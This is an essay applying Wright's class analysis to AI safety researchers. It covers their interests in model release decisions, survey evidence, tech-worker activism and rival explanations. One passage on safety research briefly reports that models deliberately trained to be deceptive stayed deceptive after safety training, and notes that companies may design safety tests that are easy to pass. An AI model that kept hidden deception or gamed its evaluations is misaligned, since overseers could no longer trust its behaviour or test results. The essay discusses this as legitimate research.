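The first step also fits some safety staff better than others. Ana supervises nobody and has no vested shares, so she shares an owner's interests mainly through the share grant she is waiting for. In his class scheme of the 1970s, Wright placed research scientists between the working class and the self-employed, and the self-employed have no particular stake in when a large company launches a product.

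An owner's interests usually favour release. The exception is when a model is dangerous enough to threaten the company's value, as in the case of Chitra's shares.

### What a worker stands to gain

In the 2004 chapter, Wright lists material interests as standards of living, working conditions, level of toil, leisure, material security "and other things". Almost everyone cares about these. They become class interests because a person's class location shapes the opportunities and trade-offs they face in pursuing them. Ana and a large shareholder may both want a month off, but only Ana needs an employer's permission to take it.

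By this definition, concern for safety can be a class interest. When a coal mine collapses, it kills miners but not the shareholders, who are elsewhere. Miners want stronger roof supports, and owners have to pay for them. The dangers that worry safety staff are different, because a pathogen that someone builds with a model's help would threaten Chitra and the shareholders as well as Ana. Rich people might isolate themselves for longer, but they could hardly count on escaping.

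Ana's interests under Wright's headings don't clearly favour a delay:

| Material interest | How a fast release could help Ana | How a delay could help Ana |
|---|---|---|
| **Living standards** | More revenue for salaries, and a higher share price | Little, unless it prevents an accident that costs her the job |
| **Working conditions** | More computing power for her team, if sales pay for it | Enough time to do the tests properly |
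| **Toil and leisure** | An earlier end to the rush | Fewer late nights before the launch |
| **Security** | An employer that stays ahead of its competitors | A smaller risk that an accident bankrupts the employer |

Some of these entries are reasons to favour delay, but not because of the danger to the public. If Ana wants another month because she is exhausted, the company could satisfy her by hiring more testers and launching on time, or by dropping half the tests.

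Most of Ana's expected loss from objecting to a release comes from the risk of dismissal, which she faces as a worker and an owner would not. Her dependence on a wage therefore gives her a strong reason to side with her employer, and her prospective shares give her another. If her interests as a worker and as a prospective owner both favour the employer, her class location can't be what divides her loyalty.

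Ana has a material interest in not dying in a catastrophe, since staying alive is the most basic form of material security, and Wright's "other things" could be read to include it. But Chitra and every shareholder have the same interest. Their class locations affect how much they would earn by taking the risk, but not whether they would survive it.

Class might also influence Ana without giving her an interest in safety. Wright treats attitudes as a secondary effect of class that can arise from what people experience at work as well as from what they earn. Every week Ana sees how a model responds to requests for help with a weapon, which most shareholders never see, and this could easily make her more worried than they are. But that experience comes from the technical content of her work, which Wright separated from class location, and an owner who ran the same tests would see the same results.

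A simpler explanation is that Ana doesn't want strangers to die. Wright notes that Marx considered talk of justice unnecessary and preferred to argue that socialism was in the interests of the working class, although Marx's own writing is full of moral judgement. Someone who attributes concern for safety to the worker's side of the job similarly looks for a material interest where a moral concern might be enough.

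### A staff-owned developer

If the conflict over safety came from the relation between employees and owners, it should disappear when the employees become the owners. Suppose the 1,000 employees of an AI developer buy the company. Each has an equal share and one vote, and nobody can dismiss a member for objecting to a release.

A competitor plans to launch a similar model next month. Launching first would earn the company an extra $300 million, or $300,000 for each member. It would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the world's population, which would raise each member's own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If members value their own lives at $10 million each, which is close to the figure US regulators use, the extra risk costs each of them $100.

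Members who consider only themselves would vote to launch, because they gain 3,000 times as much as they lose. They would be making this decision themselves, without a boss, and it would cause an average of 80,000 deaths in a world of eight billion people.

Staff ownership does change something. Ana can speak without fear for her job, so the members would at least hear about her test results before they vote. Each member also has less to gain than a single owner would. A Marxist might add that the example doesn't abolish class at all, because it turns a thousand workers into joint owners of something the rest of the world has no share in. Wright described the nationalisation of industry as giving everyone one "citizen-share", and the calculation looks very different with that many owners:

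| Owners with equal shares | Gain for each from launching first | Cost to each of their own added risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person | $300 million | $100 |
| 1,000 staff | $300,000 | $100 |
| 3 million people | $100 | $100 |
| 340 million citizens | $0.88 | $100 |

Once there are more than three million owners, even selfish ones would prefer to wait. A Marxist is therefore right that ownership matters to safety. It matters because the people who gain from the release become largely the same people who bear its risk, which has little to do with whether Ana works for a wage.

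Nationalisation might not slow the release. A government could hurry to stay ahead of another country, and the officials in charge might care more about their careers than about 88 cents. Wright thought that when a state abolishes private ownership, the bureaucrats who control how production is organised can become exploiters.

### Producers who care what they make

Wright's list covers what people get out of their jobs but leaves out any interest they have in the product. Gnisa identified this gap in research on technology workers. He argues that researchers should also study these workers as producers, who have views about what their technology is for.

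Gnisa's case rests partly on a theory by Guglielmo Carchedi, another Marxist, who wrote about the middle class in the 1970s. Carchedi separated work that any organised production would need from work that exists only because capitalists have to control labour and make a profit. Technical staff do both, since they help to make useful things and also design machinery that lets managers supervise other workers more closely.

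Safety staff fit this theory well. Any society that built powerful AI models would need someone to find out whether they help people make weapons, but only a company in a commercial race needs someone to explain why two weeks of tests are enough. If the worker's side of Ana's job is the work that would be necessary anyway, it does pull her towards safety, and it conflicts with the work she does to meet the launch date.

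This is the best defence of the claim, but it replaces interests with functions. Wright based his own account on who controls whom and what, and distinguished it from accounts based on contradictory functions. Useful work doesn't by itself give the person who does it a material interest in doing it well. Society needs bridge inspectors, but an inspector on a fixed salary earns the same for a careless inspection as for a thorough one. Most inspectors are thorough for reasons closer to professional duty than to class.

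Technical staff may still have a collective interest in deciding what their employer makes. Gnisa's main evidence comes from Serge Mallet, who studied three French companies in the 1950s. Mallet found that their engineers and technicians cared less about wages than about having a say in company decisions. At the chemical producer Caltex, engineers used their union to influence how the company approached its markets. At the electronics company Thomson-Houston, engineers went on strike to move production away from household goods and demanded that technical departments control their own budgets.

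These engineers wanted much more than better pay, which supports Gnisa's point. But a say over the product helps safety only if the people who have it want safety. The strikers at Thomson-Houston objected to household electronics because they didn't think the products had a lasting market. They were arguing for a better business strategy. Researchers at an AI developer with similar commercial concerns might demand an earlier release, especially of a model they had spent two years building.

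In 1978, Wright left open the related question of whether autonomy at work requires employees to have some control over what they produce, as well as how they produce it. If it does, Ana and Ben have a class interest in influencing releases, even if they expect to approve every model, because that influence would give them more control over their own work.

Safety staff also have a self-interested reason to favour caution. Chitra's budget and her importance in the company grow when the chief executive takes danger seriously. If the company decided that its models were harmless, it would need fewer people like Ana. This material interest encourages them to look for dangers, or at least to run more tests. But it comes from their speciality rather than their position as workers. A capitalist who owned a firm selling safety tests would have the same interest.

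Employees' interest in keeping their jobs can occasionally coincide with the public's interest in what they make. Gnisa mentions Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer whose technical staff used their expertise to support technology that would benefit workers. In the 1970s, with jobs at risk, employees drew up a plan for the company to make socially useful products such as kidney machines, which would have served patients and saved jobs. A similar case could arise at an AI developer that wanted AI models to take over safety reviews. Ana would want to keep her job, and the public might be safer with a human checking the models, so her class interest would coincide with safety. Most release decisions involve no such overlap.

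Past studies also give little reason to expect technical staff to worry about the consequences of their work. Gnisa reports that Chris Smith's study of the British Aerospace site in Bristol found engineers in the upper technical departments who looked down on manual workers' knowledge and readily used technology to deskill them. In other studies from the 1970s and 1980s, engineers identified with management's goals, favoured unlimited technical progress and did not consider the harm it might do to society. More recent research found that programmers and computer scientists mostly believed society has to adapt to technical progress because nothing can stop it.

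Smith found an exception among staff who programmed machine tools and talked to the operators every day. They respected the operators' experience, partly because it helped them write better programs. Regular contact with the people a technology affects may therefore matter more than the producer's class location. Safety staff can't have such contact with the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

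### Producers of ideas

In a late-1970s essay on intellectuals, Wright extended his concept of contradictory class locations to people whose work consists of producing ideas. He did so because his early criteria concerned control within capitalist production and, as he admitted, did not directly cover state employees, students and others outside it. In the essay, intellectuals can occupy a contradictory position because of the ideas they help to produce, as well as who gives them orders.

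Safety staff produce ideas that can help or harm their employer. Ana's report can persuade a regulator that a model is safe, or give a critic evidence that it isn't. The developer benefits from a favourable report only if people outside the company believe it, and they will believe it only if they think Ana would have reported bad news too. Her employer therefore needs her to have some independence. A newspaper owner is in a similar position, because the paper loses readers if they decide that its journalists write whatever the owner wants.

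On this view, both pulls are part of the job. Ana can feel them without having a worker's interest in safety, because her work loses its value to the company if she always approves the model. This describes the position of safety staff better than Wright's list of material interests does. It would also explain why Google cared whose names appeared on the paper that Gebru and Mitchell had worked on, since a critical paper carries more weight when the company's own experts have signed it.

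But this account depends very little on class. *A class act* recounts that Wright objected to Poulantzas's theory partly because it let politics and ideology count for almost as much as economic position. The same objection applies to assigning Ana to a contradictory location because of what she writes. The account also fits poorly with later versions of Wright's theory, in which interests follow from exploitation, because Ana doesn't gain or lose from the unequal ownership of capital by writing a critical report.

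The need for credibility also has limits. A developer needs outsiders to trust its reports in general, but it can keep that trust while leaving out one damaging result that nobody else knows about. It also gains no credibility from Ana's independence if customers and regulators never read what she writes.

### When outsiders bear the risk

The thousand owners of the staff-owned developer would receive all the profit and bear almost none of the risk. The class conflict over safety may therefore be between a developer's owners and everyone outside the company, with safety staff who argue for delay taking the outsiders' side.

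Whether this is a class conflict depends on Wright's distinction between exploitation and economic oppression. In both, one group gains by excluding another from productive resources, but Wright calls it exploitation only if the first group also takes some of what the other's labour produces.

A farmer may never have used an AI model or written anything that is in training data, but a hasty release still exposes her to some risk of a pandemic. The developer doesn't appropriate any of her labour, and its profits would be the same if she didn't exist, so it doesn't exploit her in Wright's sense.

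Economic oppression is a closer fit. The farmer has no control over the model, and the owners earn more when they spend less on protecting her. But they don't benefit from the danger itself. A landowner who charges high rents needs other people to be without land, whereas an AI developer would be glad if its model were harmless, as long as it could still launch on time. Economists would call the farmer's risk an externality, because it falls on someone who has no part in the transaction that creates it. State-owned factories and cooperatives can impose such risks too.

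A developer may profit from the labour of some outsiders, such as people who wrote its training data or rated its model's answers, and might well exploit them in Wright's sense. But their claim is about pay and ownership, and they bear the risk of a pandemic as much as the farmer does.

Wright's distinction is still useful here because it affects who holds power. Unlike an exploited worker, the farmer has nothing to withhold from the developer. But the developer needs Ana's tests, so she could, for the farmer's sake, refuse to endorse a release. That makes her a valuable ally, but her class location does not give her the farmer's interests. If she risks her job for people she has never met, she is acting against her material interests.

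Wright also predicts that exploiters will try to win over the people they exploit, while groups that gain from economic oppression will develop arguments to reassure their own members, whose moral qualms are likely to be the main difficulty. If the relation between AI developers and outsiders resembles economic oppression, his prediction implies that developers will direct much of their justification for taking risks at their own staff. One familiar argument of this kind is that less careful companies would build the same models anyway.

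This is plausible, since safety staff are among the people most likely to have qualms. But developers have reasons to reassure the public too, because they need them as customers and voters. Researchers could compare what a developer tells its employees about risk with what it tells the public. Wright's prediction would have some support if the internal messages dealt mostly with whether the work is morally acceptable and the public ones mostly with how useful the products are.

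### Safety research that pays

Often there is no conflict to explain, because the safety work helps the employer. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research. They then asked whether each type would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its models more useful. These are some of the types they compared:

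| Type of research | Share of papers | Main effects on the company |
|---|---:|---|
| **Better use of human feedback** | 39% | Makes models more helpful and less likely to offend |
| **Interpretability** (how a model works inside) | 24% | Attracts talented researchers and may lead to better models |
| **Robustness** (reliability in unusual situations) | 13% | Allows use in fields such as surgery and driving |
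| **Safety evaluations** (tests for dangerous properties) | 11% | Help to satisfy regulators, but a failed test can hurt the company's reputation |
| **Power-seeking** (whether models try to gain power) | 4% | May make models less useful for complex tasks |
| **Model organisms** (models built to show a danger) | 1% | May alarm the public and encourage regulation |

Training on human feedback is the clearest case where safety and profit coincide. In the standard method, people judge a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much better at doing what users ask. If Ana worked on it, the same improvement could reduce harmful answers and increase sales, so her loyalties would not be divided, whatever her class location.

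Concern for safety and class interest diverge in research on model organisms. The term comes from biology, where researchers study mice to learn about people. In AI, it means a fairly simple model that researchers have deliberately given a dangerous trait to study it and test remedies. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that the models generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

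If Ana got a similar result with her employer's own safety training a week before a launch, it would be valuable to the public and awkward for the company. Delaney and colleagues point out that such findings give regulators evidence of danger. The findings may also make a company easier to sue, because a court is more likely to find negligence if the company knew about the problem. The work rarely helps improve a product, because the models in these experiments are simpler than the newest ones.

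Safety evaluations can help or hurt the company's interests, depending on the result. A model that passes is easier to sell and to defend before a regulator, so the company welcomes Ana's tests until the model fails one. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying outsiders to design the tests only partly solves this problem, because companies may prefer to hire those with easier tests.

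Delaney and colleagues counted only published papers and deliberately left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis. The omission matters for model organisms, because researchers at Anthropic pioneered the method although it seemed to be against the company's commercial interests. Delaney and colleagues expected most companies to keep finding such work unattractive. That now looks too pessimistic, since OpenAI has advertised for a misalignment researcher to build demonstrations of this kind. The incentive itself may have changed, if deception became a bigger commercial problem as companies gave their models more independence.

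A comparison of safety staff in different class locations would therefore have to control for the type of research they do. Suppose executives support releases more often than researchers do. If most of the researchers in the sample work on model organisms, and most of the executives oversee improvements to human feedback, the difference may reflect how often each group finds something their employer doesn't want to hear.

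## Whether class location predicts attitudes and collective action

Nobody has published such a comparison of safety staff, but Wright ran a similar one on national workforces. He held that class structure only limits how people think and organise, so he expected it to predict their opinions imperfectly.

### How class is supposed to set limits

Wright argued in *Classes* that class structure distributes the resources people need to act, alone or together. It therefore shapes what they can realistically attempt and, eventually, what they think they can attempt. He divided class consciousness into three parts: the courses of action people believe are open to them, what they expect each to lead to, and how much they want those results.

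All three could affect what Ana does about her test result. It may not occur to her that she could write to the state's attorney general. She may expect a competitor to release a similar model anyway. She may care more about her shares than about the danger, or the reverse. Two researchers with identical jobs could differ on any of these points, so Wright predicted only "at least a weak tendency" for people's views to match their class interests. He expected a stronger tendency where unions and political parties describe the world in terms of class.

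Wright's claim about limits is hard to refute because it rules out very little. In *Reflections on Classes* (1987), he gave one example of an alignment he considered impossible, with capitalists, managers and workers on one side and experts and small proprietors on the other. His statistical prediction was more demanding, because it required attitudes to change steadily as authority and scarce skill increase. Ben's attitudes should therefore fall somewhere between Ana's and Chitra's.

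### Scores in Sweden and the United States

Wright tested this with surveys from around 1980 of about 1,500 working people in the United States and 1,200 in Sweden. Six questions made up the attitude scale. They asked, for example, whether big corporations have too much power, whether employees could run their workplace without bosses, and whether the law should stop companies from replacing strikers. Someone who took the workers' side on every question scored +6, and someone who took the owners' side on every question scored −6. These are the average scores for the locations closest to those of safety staff, with capitalists and ordinary workers for comparison:

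| Class location | United States | Sweden |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Capitalists** | −1.31 | −2.00 |
| **Expert managers** | −1.46 | −0.70 |
| **Expert supervisors** | −0.78 | +0.07 |
| **Experts with no authority** | −0.09 | +1.29 |
| **Workers with no scarce skills** | +0.78 | +2.60 |

The order is almost exactly what Wright predicted. American expert managers were slightly more favourable to owners than the capitalists were, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the capitalists in the sample ran small firms, and the Swedish figure for capitalists is based on only about eight people.

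Class explained 6% of the variation in scores in the United States and 13% in Sweden. Knowing an American's class location would therefore reduce the typical error in guessing their score by about 3%. Wright thought these figures were low partly because many people answer surveys carelessly, and he noted that even 15% is respectable for a study of attitudes.

Class location can be a weak predictor of individual attitudes and still reveal a difference between groups. Wright's results imply that American scores had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert with no authority would be more favourable to workers than a randomly chosen expert manager roughly two times in three. That is better than chance, but not enough to predict any one expert's attitudes with much confidence.

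The gap in attitudes between capitalists and workers was more than twice as large in Sweden as in the United States. Class also explained twice as large a share of the variation in scores, which would not happen if Swedes had simply given answers that were more extreme by the same factor. Wright credited the Swedish labour movement, which had organised many white-collar staff and even managers. Swedish expert managers who belonged to a union averaged +0.04, while the few who did not averaged −2.47. Managers who already liked unions may have been more willing to join, so the difference doesn't show how much membership changed their attitudes.

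Ben could not easily follow the Swedish example in California, because American law generally keeps managers out of unions. If Wright is right about Sweden, this rule pushes people like Ben towards the owners' side, in addition to any effect of the job itself.

Gender complicated the pattern for experts like Ana. Among American experts with no authority, men averaged −0.83 and women +0.58, a wider gap than between all experts and all expert supervisors. The sample included only about 25 of each, and there was almost no such difference in Sweden. But Wright later admitted that he had expected class to work much the same way for women and men, and that this was "simply not the case".

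None of the six questions concerned dangerous products. A researcher could reject strikes, admire large corporations and still want to delay a model's release by a year. The surveys therefore support a link between authority and sympathy for employers in disputes between capital and labour, but they can't show that authority goes with support for an early release.

### Later surveys

*Class Counts* extended the comparison to Japan. In *Class structure, class consciousness and class formation*, from the 2000 edition, Wright (2000) again asked whether attitudes followed class location. He also asked which classes formed ideological coalitions and how this differed between the three countries. By then his general claims had become more cautious. In *The continuing relevance of class analysis*, Wright (1996) called it implausible that class is the most important explanation of everything in social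 life, but maintained that it has "real, if variable" effects on how individuals see the world.

Class predicts attitudes to redistribution better in some countries than in others. *The paradox of attitudes to redistribution across European countries* used survey data from 44 nations in 2008–09 and found that class differences in support for redistribution tended to be smaller in more unequal countries, because working-class people there were less egalitarian. Material interests alone would suggest the opposite, since poorer people have more to gain from redistribution when inequality is greater. Possible reasons given in the study are political discourse, social mobility and individualistic values.

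The sociologist Geoffrey Wodtke tested a simpler class scheme based on ownership and authority. In a 2016 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, he found that income differences between classes in the United States had grown by about 60% since the 1980s. Class in something like Wright's sense thus still matters a great deal for pay. If attitudes had simply followed pay, political differences between the classes should have grown too, but Wodtke's income figures can't show whether they did.

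### Objections to the survey method

In *Historical Materialism by Cross-Sectional Survey Design*, the Canadian sociologist David Hubka objected that Wright's surveys questioned people only once. He argued that Wright had to assume that class position precedes attitudes, because data from a single moment can't show how either developed. Hubka thought class was more interesting as something to explain than as an explanation, and that Wright's project would be most valuable if someone repeated it.

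His objection is especially serious for safety staff, because people often choose this work for its purpose. Someone who fears AI is more likely to apply for Ana's job than for one in sales. A chief executive may also promote researchers who rarely object, in which case Chitra was agreeable before she became an executive. A survey that found executives less worried than researchers would fit this explanation as well as Wright's. Wright controlled for age, sex and whether people came from working-class backgrounds, but these controls can't remove the effect of choosing a job for its purpose.

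Other critics doubted that questionnaires measure class consciousness at all. People may tell an interviewer something different from what they would say on a picket line. Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who had studied a factory by working there as a machine operator, published a critique of Wright's method and an alternative to it in the same journal issue as *Reflections on Classes*.

Wright accepted that survey answers are two steps removed from class consciousness. Consciousness produces attitudes, and attitudes produce answers only in an interview, which some people treat as an exam. But he argued that critics must explain why this distortion would produce the particular pattern he found. Careless or nervous answers would normally blur the differences between classes rather than create them.

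That defence works well for an anonymous national survey but less well for a survey of safety staff. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chitra are equally worried about a model, and their employer asks for their views. Chitra may understate her worry because a leaked answer could lower the share price, and Ben may do the same to protect his unvested shares. A colleague with little equity and several job offers has less reason to hold back. The answers would then vary with class location even though the beliefs did not. Class could still have a real effect on what people say, but researchers could easily mistake it for an effect on what they think.

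Wright described the surveys' direct results as relatively modest and often ambiguous, and thought the main benefit was that measuring class had forced him to define it clearly. Burawoy (2020), in *A Tale of Two Marxisms*, recalls that Wright's programme of class analysis "tailed off" in the last two decades of his life, when he gave more attention to designs for better institutions.

### Why some engineers began to call themselves workers

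Surveys measure opinions, but a developer is more likely to change a release if its staff act together. Tarnoff uses Wright's concept of contradictory class locations to explain why technology staff began to act together in the late 2010s. For decades before that, most had thought of themselves as professionals, creatives or entrepreneurs.

Tarnoff's account begins with workers in much less contradictory class locations. Between 2014 and 2017, about 5,000 security guards, cafeteria staff and other subcontracted service workers in Silicon Valley joined unions. A 2016 study estimated that they earned around $20,000 a year on average, less than the median annual rent in Santa Clara County. The Tech Workers Coalition, founded by a union organiser and a software engineer, encouraged better-paid office staff to help. At Facebook, some of these staff handed out union leaflets and signed organisers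 in as their guests. One told Tarnoff that he had previously absorbed the industry's hostility to unions, and that the campaign taught him practical skills such as finding points of leverage.

Donald Trump's election in 2016 gave office staff a reason to use those skills. Many were dismayed when executives who had condemned Trump during the campaign met him soon after he won, and they feared that their companies would build software to track Muslims or help deport immigrants. Nearly 3,000 people signed a pledge to refuse such work. According to Tarnoff, engineers learned from these conflicts that they had no say over what their companies built, however well they were paid.

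In less than two years, walkouts at Google turned from protesting government policy to making demands of the company. In January 2017, more than 2,000 employees protested against Trump's ban on entry from seven mostly Muslim countries. Google's chief executive spoke at the protest, and the staff demanded nothing from the company. The organisers of the much larger walkout of November 2018 turned down a meeting with senior executives and issued five demands. Google then agreed to stop forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration. Between the two walkouts, staff also won their campaign against Project Maven, the Pentagon drone contract.

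Google's engineers had much the same jobs, salaries and share grants in 2017 and 2018, so their class location can't explain why they acted in 2018 and not in 2017. Tarnoff compares the idea "I am a worker" to a hypothesis that people test against their experience. A subcontracted janitor finds plenty of evidence for it, while an engineer finds evidence both for and against, so events and organisers have more influence over which side the engineer takes. This fits Wright's view that class only sets limits, but that view would also have fitted if engineers had done nothing for a decade.

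Subcontracted office staff made the comparison harder to ignore, because they sometimes did the same work as permanent employees. In March 2019, Google had 121,000 temporary and contract staff and 102,000 full-time employees. When it cut short the contracts of 34 people who wrote for its voice assistant, more than 900 colleagues signed a letter of protest, and the company promised better minimum standards for subcontracted workers in the United States. Tarnoff thinks these alliances showed engineers that the same could happen to them. Safety staff might learn the same lesson from contractors who test models or rate their answers, if the two groups have much contact.

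Skilled staff can also put pressure on a company without striking, because executives worry that unhappy employees will leave. But this doesn't protect individual organisers. In November and December 2019, Google fired five employees who had been involved in organising.

Tarnoff notes that many office staff preferred to justify their protests in terms of professional ethics or corporate responsibility, not class. He had been involved with the Tech Workers Coalition since 2016, so the people he met may have been more likely than most engineers to think in terms of class. Ana would most likely object to a release as a scientist who has found a danger. If so, she may never go through the process Tarnoff describes, in which people discover that they are workers and then act, but she may still act.

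The sociologist Robert Dorschel instead argues, in *A New Middle-Class Fraction with a Distinct Subjectivity* (2022), that technology workers form a distinct part of the middle class with a social conscience of its own. He draws on interviews in the United States and Germany. On this view, an engineer can object to a harmful product without identifying with cafeteria staff. If Tarnoff is right, protests should be more common where office staff have worked alongside organised service workers. Such contact should matter much less on Dorschel's account, because the concern belongs to the engineers' own culture. Both could be partly right, and Tarnoff's evidence can't separate the two accounts because it comes mostly from places where protests happened.

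### Petitions and a union at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's employees are a closer comparison for safety staff, because they build the models themselves. *Time* reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the staff, had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its work with military organisations. They had received no meaningful response, according to *Time*. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The *Financial Times* reported that April that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of this change.

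About 4,000 Google employees, also around 5% of the staff at the time, signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven. Google gave up the contract that year but abandoned the promise in 2025, so the share of staff who object is a poor guide to the outcome. Google faced much stronger competition in AI by 2025, and the dismissals of 2019 may have made its employees more cautious, but neither explanation for the different outcomes has been tested.

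Neither newspaper account breaks the Google DeepMind staff down by rank or team, so it isn't clear whether managers or safety researchers took part. If the 200 signatures came from junior engineers, we could infer little from them about Ben, and even less about Chitra. American law generally excludes managers from unions, but British law does not. If Wright's explanation of the Swedish results is right, team leaders in London should be more willing to join a collective protest than team leaders in San Francisco with similar jobs and shareholdings.

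Owning shares in their employer can unite staff as effectively as common grievances can. When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, the dispute over his removal had put a planned sale of their shares in doubt.

Most of these protests also concerned who would use a technology. People with very different jobs can sign a petition against a military contract, and the company can turn down the customer. But a release decision often depends on a confidential test result that few employees have seen. Ana can't ask 4,000 colleagues to support a finding she isn't allowed to show them. Safety staff may therefore object through internal reviews or resign alone, even when they feel as strongly as the Maven protesters did.

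### What a useful survey would measure

In August 2026, Anthropic polled its staff and the American public, and published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap*. Among employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

This gap can't be used to test Wright's theory, because Anthropic's employees differ from the public in knowledge, education, age and reasons for choosing their jobs, as well as in class location. They may expect rapid progress because they have seen unreleased models, because they own shares that would benefit from it, or because people who expected it were more likely to apply. The question also concerned what AI will be able to do, and someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could want to release the next model immediately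 or delay it for years.

Comparing employees of the same company would be useful, but no developer appears to have published a survey of its staff's views on releases, broken down by rank, role or shareholding. Such a survey should cover whether respondents supervise others, whether they can block a release or only advise on it, how easily they could find another job, and how many vested and how many unvested shares they hold.

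Everyone could then read the same invented test result and recommend how long to delay the model, so the survey would not confuse the effect of class with the effect of researchers' greater access to alarming evidence. An outside organisation would have to run the survey and keep the answers from the employer, for the same reason that weakens Wright's defence of his method. Even then, if Chitra were her company's only executive in charge of safety, she would know that her answers could identify her.

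The small number of safety staff is a serious obstacle. Suppose team leaders differ from researchers by as much, relative to the spread of answers, as American expert supervisors differed from experts with no authority in Wright's survey. A study would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing executives with researchers would take only about 50 of each, because the corresponding gap in Wright's survey was twice as large, but the leading developers combined may not have 50 safety executives. A study would have to combine several companies or include executives from outside safety, whose jobs differ in many other ways.

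Vesting dates help avoid some of these problems. Ana's knowledge and values will hardly change between month eleven and month thirteen, but her first shares will vest. If the fear of losing shares keeps people quiet, new recruits should raise more objections just after their first vesting date than just before it. Repeating the same survey with the same people could also show whether researchers' attitudes change after a promotion. If Ana became a team leader and then grew more willing to approve releases, that would be better evidence for Wright than any difference between her and Ben today. If she had already been unusually willing to approve them before her promotion, Hubka's objection would look stronger.

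## Other explanations of how safety staff behave

If Ana raised more objections after her first shares vested, that would suggest money had kept her quiet. It would not show that her class position had, because an ordinary conflict of interest explains the change just as well without a theory of owners and workers. Three other explanations compete with Wright's: professional duty, the belief that a careful developer makes the world safer, and the developer's control over what its staff know.

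### Professional duty without a profession

A professional duty is an obligation that comes with an occupation, whoever the employer is. A doctor who refuses to give a dangerous drug can cite rules that bind every other doctor the hospital might ask, and the hospital can't legally replace her with someone who has no licence. The hospital therefore has to take her refusal seriously, even if she has no authority over anyone.

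Ana has no such backing. Nobody needs a licence to test an AI model, so her employer can give the work to anyone willing to approve the release, and that person wouldn't risk losing a licence. The code of ethics for members of the Association for Computing Machinery includes avoiding harm, but membership is voluntary. The American licensing exam for software engineers ended in 2019 because so few people took it. Even in older branches of engineering, most US states let manufacturers employ engineers without a licence, so someone who designs car brakes may be in much the same position as Ana.

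Gnisa describes a line of research that treats professions as a way of controlling who may do certain work, through degrees, associations and licences. This control does not always bring professionals closer to other workers. In the United States, Germany and France, engineers won legally protected degrees and became less keen on collective organising. British engineers, who mostly trained on the job, identified more with manual workers. A licence for safety staff might therefore make it easier for Ana to refuse, but make her less likely to side with the contractors who rate her model's answers.

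People can feel a professional duty without holding a licence. If duty explains their conduct, a researcher who trained in medicine or aviation safety should object more readily than a colleague who has the same job and shares but came from a start-up, and a promotion should make little difference to how readily either objects. Wright's theory gives no reason to expect training to have this effect, and it predicts that a promotion would make a difference.

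### Belief in a careful developer

Some safety staff may support a release because they think it makes the world safer. They reason that somebody will build powerful AI in any case, so careful people should be among the first to do it.

Suppose Ana thinks that releasing her employer's model now would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. If she also thinks that a delay would give the lead to a reckless competitor and add a 3 in 10,000 chance, she should support the release even if she owns no shares. With the same class location and test result, she should ask for the delay if she thinks the competitor is as careful as her employer, so that falling behind would add no danger.

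This belief is also convenient for anyone with a large share grant, which makes it hard to separate from self-interest. One test is whether the belief responds to evidence. If competitors adopted better safeguards, people who sincerely held it should become more willing to accept a delay, while people who held it mainly because it suited them would probably find another reason to release.

### Secrecy, hiring and departures

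Staff can't object to a danger they have never heard of. A developer decides who sees test results, whom it hires and, to some extent, who stays. These decisions can produce agreement among staff without persuading or paying anyone.

Departures alone can greatly reduce the share of safety staff who are worried about their employer, even if nobody changes their mind and everyone who stays keeps the same class location. In a hypothetical group of 100 safety staff, 30 think their employer is reckless. Each year, 30% of the worried group and 10% of the others leave. After three years, about 61 people remain and only 10 of them are worried, so the worried share has fallen from 30% to 17%. If the company has filled every vacancy with people who trust it, the share is 10%.

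If this explanation is right, how staff behave should depend on what information they have access to and when they joined. A junior researcher who has seen an alarming result should be more likely to object than an equally junior one who hasn't. Outsiders who see the same result should react like the insiders who saw it.

### Ordinary conflict of interest

People have a conflict of interest when a personal gain could sway a judgement they are supposed to make for someone else's benefit. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) argued that researchers whose careers, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. Yampolskiy compared them to the tobacco company representatives who assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and thought any ethics panel would flag the conflict. But he was writing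 about AI researchers in general and did not measure how much money affects their judgement. His argument is harder to apply to safety staff, because their careers can also benefit from AI being dangerous.

This explanation makes some of the same predictions as Wright's, but it also applies to people who have no class location in the company. An outside consultant who could lose a $2 million contract should be about as reluctant to object as an employee who could lose $2 million of shares. Wright's theory also predicts that authority matters, so Ben should be more sympathetic to the company than a researcher who has the same salary and shares but manages nobody. If the two behave alike, class explains nothing about their behavior that money doesn't already explain.

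| Explanation | Two people in the same class location should differ if one of them… |
|---|---|
| **Professional duty** | trained in a field that teaches people to refuse unsafe work |
| **Belief in a careful developer** | thinks the competitors are much more reckless |
| **Control of information** | has seen the alarming result |
| **Conflict of interest** | has more money at stake |

### Exit, voice and loyalty

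The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) offers a way to describe what safety staff can do, whatever their reasons. When a firm or organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit), try to change it by complaining (voice), or stay and say nothing. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and gives them a reason to speak up instead.

Hirschman's loyal member stays because she thinks the organisation can still improve. A loyalty rent does not produce this kind of loyalty. A large unvested grant makes exit expensive for Ben, but it gives him no reason to use his voice and may give him a reason not to.

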